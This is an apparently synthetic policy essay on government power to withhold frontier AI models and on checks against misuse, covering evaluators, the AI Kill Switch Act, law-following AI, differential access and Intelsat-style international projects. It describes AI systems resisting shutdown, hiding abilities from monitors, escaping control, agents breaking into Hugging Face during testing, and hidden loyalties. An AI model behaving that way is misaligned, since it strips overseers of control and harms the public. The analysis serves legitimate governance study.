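Officials would also need independent technical findings. In June Anthropic (2026) published a legislative framework that would make large developers engage an evaluator with no financial interest in them. The evaluator would see the developer's most capable models and its full risk report, then publish a review. In one version, a government agency could act only in four situations:

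- the developer had not completed the required reports or evaluation
- the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest
- the evaluator had too little time or access
- the developer's or the evaluator's assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards

The agency could not act on its own opinion of the risk. This would make political favouritism harder, but Anthropic has an interest in limiting its regulator's power. If the NSA learned of a danger the evaluator had missed, it might have to persuade an evaluator before anyone could act.

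Critics also fear regulatory capture, in which companies get rules that favour them over their competitors. *What’s Worse Than an “FDA for AI”?* quotes David Sacks, who accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The coalition that wrote to Trump also worried about capture, but blamed secrecy, because only the largest companies had seen the framework. Publishing the framework would remove that advantage, but would not stop developers from choosing lenient evaluators. To prevent this, Anthropic suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) thinks government testers might be faster, since there are only about five frontier developers. But those testers would work for the same government that wanted to withhold the model.

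The company would then get written reasons and a chance to reply. The senators asked about both, and about how officials record model changes that they request informally while threatening an export order. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 after a request, so the law would have to treat a request to delay or restrict a release as a decision too. Otherwise, officials could avoid the law by making informal requests instead of issuing formal orders.

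The best argument against all these steps is that they take time. If attackers are using a model to shut down hospitals, officials cannot wait for a hearing. Anthropic's framework suggests that the agency should normally have to sue, but could act at once against an imminent catastrophe. An emergency order would end after a set period unless a court upheld it.

The law must also settle what happens when officials miss a deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology criticised a proposal that would let developers release a model if government testers had not finished in time, because the safeguard would then depend on how well the testers were staffed. But making developers wait until testing is finished would let officials withhold a model by working slowly. An emergency order is different because officials have already acted, so it is reasonable for the order to lapse unless they justify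 it.

Appeals may help less than they seem to, because judges often defer to the executive on national security. A court blocked the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, as the EFF had urged, but a Washington appeals court upheld a second designation under a different law. The wording of the law matters because a judge can check whether an evaluator found a specific ability, but will probably accept an official's word that a risk was "unacceptable".

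Finally, officials would report each decision to Congress. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026) describes a bill that would give developers seven days to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous abilities and security breaches. The department would then have 48 hours to notify Congress of the most serious cases. Congress could set the same 48-hour deadline for reporting orders to withhold a model, with a classified annex for evidence that officials cannot publish. Sharing this evidence would increase the risk of leaks, but Congress already receives secret reports about intelligence operations.

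### The June order under such a process

The Cato Institute judged the June order against some traditional principles of the rule of law and found that it met none of them. The public learned of the order from Anthropic instead of the government, AI companies had no warning that officials might use export law this way, and the legal basis was doubtful. Officials also did not restrict similar models from other companies.

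Under a statutory process, the evidence would probably have been the first obstacle. Amazon, whose researchers found the jailbreak, is a major investor in Anthropic, so it would not count as an independent evaluator. Officials would have had to ask someone else to repeat the test, preferably on other companies' models as well. If that evaluator had found in mid-June that other models could write the same exploit, as Anthropic later reported, officials would have had little reason to treat Fable 5 as a special danger.

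Written notice would also have settled a factual dispute. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Anthropic had refused. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow problem. If officials had made the request in writing, with a deadline, Anthropic could have trained its new classifier while Fable 5 stayed on sale, or the public would have known that it had declined to do so.

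Written reasons might have narrowed the order, because officials would have had to justify its worldwide scope and make separate findings for Mythos 5.

If officials had declared an emergency anyway, under a law that limited such orders to seven days, the order would have lapsed on 19 June unless a judge upheld it. Fable 5 actually stayed offline until 1 July. The judge might have upheld the order, especially if the government had secret evidence. On the public evidence, a demand for a quick repair seems more likely than a shutdown of both models. But these limits would have no effect if officials could still use export law instead, so Congress would have to make the new process the only way to withhold a model on safety grounds.

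### The AI Kill Switch Act

U.S. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the narrower *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The bill would require developers to be able to slow down, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems. It covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop and earned at least $500 million in the previous year.

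The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown, or something milder, after any of these incidents:

- A system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- A system does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage.
- A system hides an ability, intention or action from the people or programs monitoring it.
- A system escapes control, which the bill defines as pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

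A jailbreak is not on the list, so based on the evidence made public, the department could not have used this power against Fable 5 in June. But the definition of lost control is broad enough to cover the small unintended things that models often do. The main protection against abuse is a requirement that the response be proportionate to the incident.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and would have to obey in the meantime. The department would then have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company would also have 60 days to petition the federal appeals court in Washington, which upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic. Penalties could reach $20 million a day for defying an emergency order and $2 million for other violations.

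The department would have to report each order to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline for the report and no expiry date for the order. It also does not require an independent finding that an incident happened. These omissions are easier to defend when a system is causing harm than when officials fear that it might.

The bill might not have covered the OpenAI breach that prompted it. It exempts "red-teaming or other structured testing", meaning deliberate attempts to find a system's faults. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began in such a test, with an unreleased model. The revenue rule could create another gap, because a model launched in June would have earned nothing the year before. The bill lets the department close that gap by changing the definitions. An order could not switch off copies of an open-weight model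 that people had already downloaded.

CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* argues that hackers could use a compulsory switch to shut down AI in banks and power grids, and compares the switch to the flawed Clipper chip of the 1990s. The comparison is weaker for hosted models, because developers can already turn them off, as Anthropic did within hours. The bill would mainly stop them from giving up that ability. The article also warns that foreign governments will hesitate to rely on AI that Washington can switch off, and this objection is harder to answer. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) mentions a further fear that future models may be able to bypass a switch.

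On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, wanted Congress to pass it before the new members arrived on 3 January. Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, also supports a kill switch and hoped for some AI legislation in that period, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*. If Congress does not act by then, the bill lapses and Lieu will have to introduce it again. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of both chambers in November. The new House would therefore be friendlier to the bill, but Trump could still veto it.

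### An equities process for AI models

Court review works only if somebody brings a case. Anthropic did not sue over the June order, and nobody outside government could sue over a state model they didn't know existed. A board inside the government might help in both situations, as the Vulnerabilities Equities Process is meant to when an agency wants to keep a software flaw secret.

No such board reviewed the June order. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework completed in August involves officials from several parts of the administration, but a group of officials may still all want the same thing. The process for software flaws at least gives a vote to agencies that protect computers. A version for AI models could look like this:

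| | Software flaws | AI models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who starts a case | The agency that finds the flaw | An agency that wants to withhold a company's model, or has built its own |
| Who decides | A board of intelligence, military and civilian agencies | The same board, plus the health department and the government's model testers |
| What they weigh | The flaw's value to spies against the danger to other users | What the model adds to existing tools, who would lose it, and how soon others will match it |
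| What they can choose | Disclosure, secrecy or something in between | Full release, a delay, selective access or secrecy |
| When a decision ends | The board reconsiders it every year | After 60 days, unless the board votes again |

The proposed limit is 60 days rather than a year because other developers catch up quickly, and a yearly review could come after the reason for withholding had disappeared. The board would have to justify its decision at least once before a rival was likely to match the model. The board could also end a restriction early if a freely available model passed the same test.

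If a model were exceptionally good at finding flaws in medical software, the NSA might want to keep it for spying on foreign hospitals' networks, while the health department would want American hospitals to have it. The board could give the model to the software's makers for 60 days and then allow a general release. If the government had built the model, the board could keep the weights secret but require the agency to report the flaws it found.

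The government's process for disclosing software flaws gives reasons to doubt that a similar one would work for AI, since agencies at first ignored it and its board still votes in secret. Congress could put the deadlines into law and require yearly figures, including the number of models withheld. But there are so few frontier models that even reporting one as withheld might alert foreign spies. The full record would probably have to go to the congressional intelligence committees, which could object but could not easily tell the public why.

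### Checks on how officials use AI

A fair decision to withhold a model does not ensure that officials use it well. Companies can impose limits, but a presidential memorandum of June 2026 aimed to reduce their control. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes a clause directing security agencies to ensure that no company can disable or secretly alter AI that the military depends on. This aim is reasonable, since a supplier should not be able to switch off a weapon in battle, but reducing companies' control makes checks inside the government more important.

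One remedy in the literature on AI-enabled coups is to give several branches of government the same AI capabilities. If Congress and the courts had AI as good as the president's, their staff could check claims about a foreign threat or look for signs of a plot. Opposition members could use it through congressional committees, so that the ruling party did not control every request.

Amodei would extend this principle to citizens. Anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the government would have a right to AI at least as capable as whatever officials may use in that action. This would not necessarily require giving the public access to dangerous models. A tax authority, for example, could comply by using a publicly available model itself. The right would be much harder to honour in a case that depended on classified AI.

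The main objection to wider access is that the model's weights could be stolen. Hosted access would reduce this risk because users in Congress would not need the weights, but whoever ran the servers could cut them off. Someone plotting to seize power would have a strong reason to do that first. Congress could avoid this by running a copy on its own secure computers, though that would give spies another target.

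Investigators would also need records of what officials did with the AI. Axios reports that the administration's framework requires detailed logs of who has access to the models. To detect misuse, an inspector would need to know what each person asked for and what the system did. Adding to each entry a short code calculated from the previous entry could expose tampering, because the later codes would no longer match if someone deleted or changed an old entry. An outside inspector would need to keep copies of the codes, or the person altering the log could recalculate them all. A foreign spy could learn a great deal about American operations from such a log, so few people could safely be allowed to read it.

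An audit for hidden loyalties tests whether a developer has trained an AI to secretly serve one person. The 2025 experiment with a planted objective suggests that auditors of a government system would need access to its weights and training data, as well as permission to ask it questions. They would also have to confirm that the version they examined was the one in use, and repeat the audit after each update. Even then, failing to find a hidden loyalty would not prove there was none.

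It might be easier to find someone who helped to create such a loyalty than to find the loyalty itself. Anthropic's framework would require developers to give staff and contractors an anonymous way to raise concerns, and would forbid retaliation against those who go to the authorities in good faith. Staff on a classified project would need a similar way to reach people with security clearances. American intelligence staff can already take urgent complaints to an inspector general and then to Congress. But in 2019 the acting director of national intelligence at first withheld from Congress a complaint about Trump's dealings with Ukraine, although the inspector general had judged it urgent. Staff might trust the system more if they could go directly to members of Congress from both parties.

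Amodei also proposes that judges or a legal review panel hold an "off switch" for fully autonomous weapons, and that governments ban their domestic use. With the switch, a judge could stop an illegal operation without persuading the soldiers. But in wartime, the enemy would try to find and use the switch, and a judge might be too slow or too cautious. A domestic ban avoids these wartime problems, but a president planning a coup might ignore it unless the weapons refused to operate.

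### Law-following AI

*Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and co-authors, proposes that developers build AI agents to refuse orders that break the law. It contrasts these with "AI henchmen", which would serve their users loyally even when that meant committing crimes. Fear of prison, which restrains some human officials, would not restrain an AI. O'Keefe and his co-authors argue that the law should give AI agents duties of their own, though not necessarily rights, and that this is especially important for AI that does the government's work.

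The main difficulty is deciding what the law requires when people disagree. Officials may want the AI to defer to the government's own lawyers. In February 2025 Trump signed an order making his and the attorney general's interpretations of the law binding on executive-branch employees. If the same rule applied to AI, a president could make a system obey almost any order by declaring it legal.

Courts are more independent but often rule too late. South Korea's Constitutional Court removed Yoon Suk Yeol four months after he declared martial law, but the soldiers at parliament had to decide that night whether to obey their orders. An AI system designed to follow the law would have had to judge for itself whether those orders were legal. That case was fairly clear, because the constitution gives parliament the power to end martial law and does not let the president stop it from meeting. Many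 orders would be harder to judge, such as one to search protesters' phones under a surveillance law that the courts have not yet interpreted.

A possible compromise is for the AI to obey court rulings, refuse plainly illegal orders and refer doubtful ones to a human lawyer outside the chain of command. Soldiers already have a duty to disobey plainly illegal orders. Someone would still have to decide which orders the AI treats as plainly illegal, and whoever trains it could shape that judgement. Publishing the rules it follows and letting several bodies test it would make a biased design easier to spot.

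The military objects that a machine might refuse a lawful order by mistake, a danger that the Washington appeals court took seriously in Anthropic's case. An enemy might also trick the AI into refusing, for example by making it believe that a missile battery was a hospital. Governments could start with uses such as domestic policing and surveillance, where a delay does less harm and where a ruler would most need the machines' obedience against the public.

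A law-following AI would also obey bad laws. If a ruling party used its majority to ban opposition newspapers, a system that followed statutes alone would help close them. A system that put the constitution first might refuse until the party appointed judges who upheld the ban.

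## Proposals for public access and shared control

Legal limits on withholding AI work only if officials obey them or courts enforce them. Other proposals would spread AI more widely, so that people have an alternative when a government withholds the strongest model. These range from letting more organisations use a company's models to having several countries jointly own one.

### Giving defenders access first

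In 2025 researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, coined the term "differential access" for controlling who can use an AI model so that defenders benefit more than attackers. They proposed three levels of access. A developer would encourage everyone to use a model with modest hacking abilities, check the identity and work of people who wanted a riskier one, and keep the most dangerous for a few organisations. These organisations would need good security, and ideally their work would protect many other people. A maker of widely used software might qualify, while a small hospital would probably need a safer model or outside help.

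OpenAI's programme for defenders, Daybreak, opened in June 2026 and gained two tiers in August. Members of Daybreak Blue use general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer restrictions on defensive work, such as reviewing code or studying malicious software. Members of Daybreak Red can also use models that OpenAI trained specially for cybersecurity, which will write a working attack to prove that a flaw is real. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* gives OpenAI's figures for how often its models completed a set of sensitive requests, such as getting round a login check:

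| Model and type of access | Requests completed |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, general users | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, the previous specialised model | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* could not verify these figures. The figures also do not show that Blue is useless, because the requests concerned advanced attack techniques, not routine code review. But defenders often have to try an attack to find out whether a flaw matters. Some security researchers complain that Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who strip the safeguards from open-weight models, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by The Vanguard USA.

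On 3 September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* announced a $1 billion commitment to subsidised access, training and technical support for essential services. About 2,000 organisations had approval by then. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* describes a first pilot for public bodies and water systems in more than 40 states. The training matters because a list of flaws is little use to a utility with nobody to fix them. Earlier in the year, a Lawfare article by the researchers who coined "differential access" had complained that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had a concrete plan for this. The subsidy also has a commercial side, since the water companies and regional banks that start using OpenAI's models may later pay full price.

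Public agencies abroad have begun to report results. Two European Union cybersecurity agencies used models from several companies to check 27 software projects for flaws. The software's maintainers assessed 88 of the possible flaws and confirmed 95 per cent of them, according to OpenAI. Poland's national response team used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in a common brand of router, and confirmed that the maker's fixes stopped attacks the team had already seen. In June, however, Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) warned that most of the world had no access to the restricted models.

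Staged access gives little protection against a government that wants to withhold a model, because officials can shorten the list of users or abolish it. R Street notes that Anthropic's staged rollout had grown to 200 organisations when the order of 12 June interrupted it. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt argue in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* that the companies' schemes are too small, so the federal government should set up its own. A federal scheme might reach many more hospitals and utilities, but it would also put officials in charge of the list. War on the Rocks suggests verified and logged access for qualified defenders, with rapid approval of new ones in a major incident. If Congress wrote that into law, officials who barred everyone else from a model would still have to let these defenders use it.

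A government that refused to share a model could still use it on other people's behalf. The institute's researchers suggest that the owner of a very capable model could test other organisations' defences as a service. OpenAI already does something similar for free software. It said in November that its GPT-6 Cyber had found at least 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, all of which it reported for repair. A hospital could benefit from such repairs without having access to the model. But to have its own defences tested, it would have to let the government examine its network and trust officials to report everything they found, which the NSA did not do with the flaw behind EternalBlue.

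### Open weights

Open weights are the only kind of access that a government cannot withdraw. If the US government withheld the strongest American model, people could keep running any model they had already downloaded, although it would probably be some months behind. To run a large model, however, most people would have to rent computers from a company that the government could also regulate. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte of memory at one byte per parameter, which is more than twelve of Nvidia's H100 chips can hold.

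Attackers can download openly released weights and remove the safeguards by training the model further, which matters most if the model could help them make biological weapons. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2016) also warned that sharing code and methods keeps competing developers close together, which leaves them less time for safety. But he thought openness would make it harder for a small group to monopolise the benefits of AI. Whether openness is worth the risk therefore depends on how dangerous the model is and how much one fears the people who would otherwise control it.

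A developer could delay publishing a model's weights until defenders had used the model to repair common software. This would help with flaws that a patch can fix, but much less with biological weapons, because vaccines and other defences take far longer to develop and distribute than software updates.

### Public computers and public models

Universities and other public bodies could build AI for people who do not want to depend on companies or the security services. In January 2024 the US National Science Foundation opened a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives academics computing time, data and models. A government task force had recommended spending $2.6 billion on the resource over six years. The pilot was much smaller and relied partly on donations from companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, so some users still depended on AI developers.

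California's CalCompute is at an earlier stage. A September 2025 state law requires officials to form a group to plan the public computing cluster and to report by 1 January 2027, but only if the legislature provides the money.

Switzerland has built a public model, Apertus, which two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released in September 2025 with its weights, its training code and a full account of its data. It did not come close to the frontier models of its time. Training the larger version, which has 70 billion parameters, took roughly 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> calculations on up to 4,096 chips. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for xAI's Grok 4, released two months earlier, is about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup>, some 80 times as many, and xAI's data centre in Memphis had around 200,000 chips.

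The American government's largest effort is the Genesis Mission, which Trump began in November 2025 to connect the Energy Department's supercomputers and scientific data for AI research. One planned machine, Solstice, would have 100,000 Nvidia chips, about 24 times as many as were used to train Apertus. In an opinion piece for Townhall, Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute values the computing power AI developers have pledged to the mission at $2.4 billion. That is nearly as much as the task force wanted for academics over six years.

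Thayer also wants every frontier developer to promise to use at least 75 per cent of its computing power to serve outsiders and no more than 25 per cent to improve its own AI, with outside evaluators checking compliance. This would make it harder for a developer to get far ahead in private, but it would not stop a government from deciding which models outsiders got.

Whether public computing protects people from a state monopoly depends on who allocates it. Anyone can download Apertus, so the Swiss government cannot withdraw it. The US Department of Energy, which also designs nuclear weapons, runs the Genesis Mission, and the mission's machines are subject to federal security rules. A future president who wanted a secret state model could train one on them without taking over a company. A university network that published its models and chose its own users would be a much better safeguard,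 but nobody has given one enough money to build a frontier model. The public projects would at least preserve some independent expertise, because academics who can train a model of moderate size are better able to judge an official's claim that a larger one is too dangerous to release.

### Public shares and open investment

Some proposals would give the public a stake in AI developers. Kim, in *Why we need a TVA for AI*, describes calls to distribute AI profits to citizens through non-voting shares, and to give governments golden shares that carry a veto when public safety is at risk. His model is the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal body that took over a dam and factories that Henry Ford had tried to acquire in 1921. He also reports calls for more government management of AI for code-breaking and national defence, where a state monopoly would be most dangerous.

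The Trump administration has already used both kinds of stake in other industries. In August 2025 it agreed to take about 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel without a seat on the board. In June it had obtained a golden share in US Steel, which lets the president veto decisions such as closing a plant. In September, US Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at a plant in Illinois after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly warned that the government would use its veto.

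Non-voting shares would not give citizens access to a model that officials withheld, but they would give the Treasury a small financial reason to end the restriction, because a company is worth less when it cannot sell its best product. A golden share, which carries veto rights, could make it easier for officials to withhold a model. With one in Anthropic, Lutnick might have stopped the release of Fable 5 without having to argue that hosted access is an export.

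In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) describes a plan that would leave AI companies in private hands but open them to investors everywhere. One or more companies would develop AGI under rules set by the host government, with stronger corporate governance and international agreements where possible. People and governments abroad could buy shares, and the host government would limit its own power to confiscate them. If a Brazilian pension fund stood to gain from an American company's success, Brazil would have less reason to oppose the company. Bostrom thinks the plan is practical because it relies on property law and stock markets, which already exist, and so could work even if AGI arrives soon.

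Critics asked in online discussions whether this amounted to letting companies do as they liked, and what would happen if one of them tried to seize power with its AI. Bostrom replied that the government would still regulate the companies or enter a partnership with them. That addresses the worry about companies, but the host government, most likely the American one, could still withhold the AI. If it did, foreign shareholders could lose money and might sue or lobby, but owning shares would not let them run the model. People with no savings would own no shares unless their governments invested for them.

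### A "CERN for AI"

Some proposals for sharing control between countries are named after CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Twelve European states founded it in 1954, and it now has 25 members. Each has one vote and pays according to its national income. CERN publishes its results, and its founding treaty bars military work.

In February 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced a €20 billion fund for several large AI data centres and compared the plan to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. The data centres would mainly provide computing power for European companies and researchers. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, has proposed something closer to a joint laboratory, which it estimated would cost €30 billion to €35 billion in its first three years.

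European governments might well join, since none of them can afford to match the American developers alone. The United States has less reason to. It has never been a full member of CERN, and joining would mean giving away its lead in AI. Without the United States, the laboratory would be one more developer, and if it could keep up, it would reduce the world's dependence on American decisions. But if frontier work were banned elsewhere, the laboratory's council would control all of it.

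The laboratory would also have to decide what to publish. CERN can be open because discoveries in particle physics are rarely useful for attacking infrastructure. If an AI laboratory published its model's weights, attackers would get them too, and if it did not, its members would have to choose who could use the model. As long as members could run their own AI projects, they would have few obligations other than keeping shared secrets. Someone in one of 25 governments might leak these secrets, and it would be hard to find out who.

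### Inspectors for AI

An inspection agency would leave development to companies and countries and check that they followed agreed rules. In May 2023, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed one for the most capable systems, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency would inspect these systems, test whether they met safety standards and restrict how developers used them.

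In 2023, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way for inspectors to check what a data centre's computers were doing. Each advanced chip would occasionally record a snapshot of the weights it was training, and the developer would give inspectors a log of the whole training run. The inspectors would repeat short stretches of the run to check whether the training described in the log produced those snapshots. They would also track who owned the chips, so that a country could not train a model on unrecorded ones.

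Chips already in use do not keep such records, and smugglers have moved advanced chips across borders despite export controls. Inspections can also miss secret work. Nuclear inspectors visited the sites Iraq had declared but did not discover its secret weapons programme until after the Gulf War of 1991. Their agency then asked its members for wider access. A rule against very large training runs would probably be easier to enforce than one against misusing a finished model, because misuse may need far fewer chips.

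An inspectorate could reveal that a secret model existed, though it would not give the public access to it. This would help against a hidden state monopoly if the inspectors could publish their findings. Because an inspectorate would not own any AI, it would be less likely than a joint laboratory to become a monopoly. It could still protect the leading countries' advantage if its rules prevented others from catching up.

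Such an agency would need both the United States and China. On 25 September 2026, after Trump met President Xi Jinping, the American government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement the next day. The next exchange was due by November. Neither government announced inspections, limits on training or shared development.

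The dialogue is good evidence that both governments see some common danger, but only weak evidence that either would open its data centres to foreigners. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963 but did not sign their first treaty limiting nuclear missiles until 1972, and even then they checked compliance with their own satellites and did not admit inspectors. AI talks could move faster if a serious accident frightened both sides, but satellites cannot show what a model is learning. In July 2025 China also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai, which it might prefer to a body in which the United States had the most votes.

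### How Intelsat worked

In Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Rose Hadshar prefer a less famous model, Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries founded it in 1964. Members paid for the satellites in proportion to their shares and also paid to use them. In return they received satellite service, a share of the profits and free access to the technical information. Companies in member countries could win contracts only if their price and quality were competitive.

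A member's votes depended on its expected use of the system, which the founders estimated from international telephone traffic. This gave the United States about 60 per cent of the votes. Later members could hold at most 17 per cent in total, and the founders gave up votes in proportion to their shares to make room, so the American share could not fall below 50.5 per cent.

The United States could therefore block any decision, but for fourteen kinds of important decision it also needed another 12.5 per cent of the votes. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 per cent between them, so at least one European country had to agree. For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 per cent after 60 days without agreement, so the Europeans could delay a launch but not prevent it if the other three countries sided with the United States. In practice, members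 made most decisions unanimously.

The Americans got these terms by promising to renegotiate them, and their dominance declined:

| Period | American share of votes | Who managed the system | Position of rivals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1964 to 1973 | About 60 per cent at first, and always over half | COMSAT, a company that Congress had created | The agreement did not allow members to build regional systems |
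| 1973 to 2001 | 40 per cent at most | COMSAT until 1979, then Intelsat itself | Members could set up separate systems through an agreed procedure |
| After 2001 | None, as Intelsat became a private company | Its private owners | Open competition |

Intelsat covered the world by 1969 and kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for over a decade. To protect that position, the United States had a policy from 1965 of not launching communications satellites that would compete with Intelsat. France and Germany, both Intelsat members, got an American launch for their Symphonie satellite in 1974 only by agreeing not to use it commercially. This restriction strengthened the case for an independent European rocket, Ariane, which first flew in 1979.

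### An "Intelsat for AGI"

MacAskill drew on this history to propose a detailed plan in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The nine founding members would include the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence with each other. The other four would be the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, chosen because the chip industry depends on them. The project would hire one or more existing companies to build its AI, and its members would ban frontier training anywhere else.

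The United States would own 52 per cent and the other founders 15 per cent between them. Countries that agreed not to train frontier models would receive 10 per cent, half of it split equally and half by population. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23 per cent, though companies would have no vote. The United States could make most decisions alone. Major ones, such as releasing weights or deploying a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of six of the nine founders.

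The founders would together hold 67 per cent, barely more than two-thirds, so a major decision would need every founder's vote unless other countries supported it. But if companies bought the whole 23 per cent and the project counted only voting shares, the United States would have 52 of the 77 votes, slightly more than two-thirds by itself, and the rule about six founders would be the only check on it.

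MacAskill also proposes protecting the other members against an American takeover by encrypting the weights and splitting them so that nobody could read them unless six founders agreed. Cryptographers know how to divide a key this way. For example, a secret number can be split among three people by drawing a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at that number and giving each person a different point elsewhere on the line. Any two people can combine their points to draw the line and find the number, but one point alone reveals nothing about it. Requiring six people out of nine works the same way, with a more complicated curve.

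The weights are more exposed when the model is running, because the computers normally have to decrypt them. Half of the project's data centres would be in the United States, so American troops could seize a working copy. MacAskill would therefore give the leaders of every founding country a kill switch for the data centres. This might deter a takeover, but it would also let one unhappy member shut down the whole project, and a hacker could do the same by gaining access to any of the nine governments' switches.

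Washington joined Intelsat although it could have built the satellites alone. It wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, and it needed other countries' permission to put ground stations on their land. It depends on allies more for AI, since a Dutch company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. MacAskill suggests that allies could threaten to withhold such equipment, while offering money and researchers if the United States agreed to share control. He admits that many such threats are far outside what governments would do now. They become more plausible if leaders believe AGI is close and that a country without it might lose all its power.

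China would be able to buy shares but would not be a founder. To encourage it to join, MacAskill leaves out Taiwan, despite Taiwan's importance to the chip supply. China would still have to give up its own frontier projects and accept an American majority, and it is harder to imagine China agreeing to that than to a dialogue about accidents. If China refused, the plan would cut it off from trade in AI, and its race with the United States might become more dangerous.

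Members could also cheat. An ally with few chips would struggle to hide a frontier project, but the United States could run one in a classified data centre. Inspectors would need access to American military sites to rule that out. The Baruch Plan of 1946 faced the same problem.

MacAskill wants the project to have a monopoly for at least a short time, so that it can slow down. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* says the first project to build superintelligence might be able to disarm every other military power and stop anyone else from building it. That is speculative, but if it is even partly right, a coalition of nine governments would have more power over everyone else than any state has had. MacAskill thinks a coalition of democracies is less likely to become a dictatorship than a single country, because each member would demand protection from the rest. He calls his support for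 the plan tentative and lists concentrated power among his main doubts.

The voting rules would also make it easier to withhold a model than to release one. Release would need the votes of six founders, so any four could block it, and the United States could block it alone with its 52 per cent share. Countries that had stopped training frontier models would get cheap but restricted hosted access, and could not get anything better from another developer. The plan would make it harder for an American president to use the strongest AI against the other members, but a Kenyan hospital that the project refused could not get a comparable model elsewhere.
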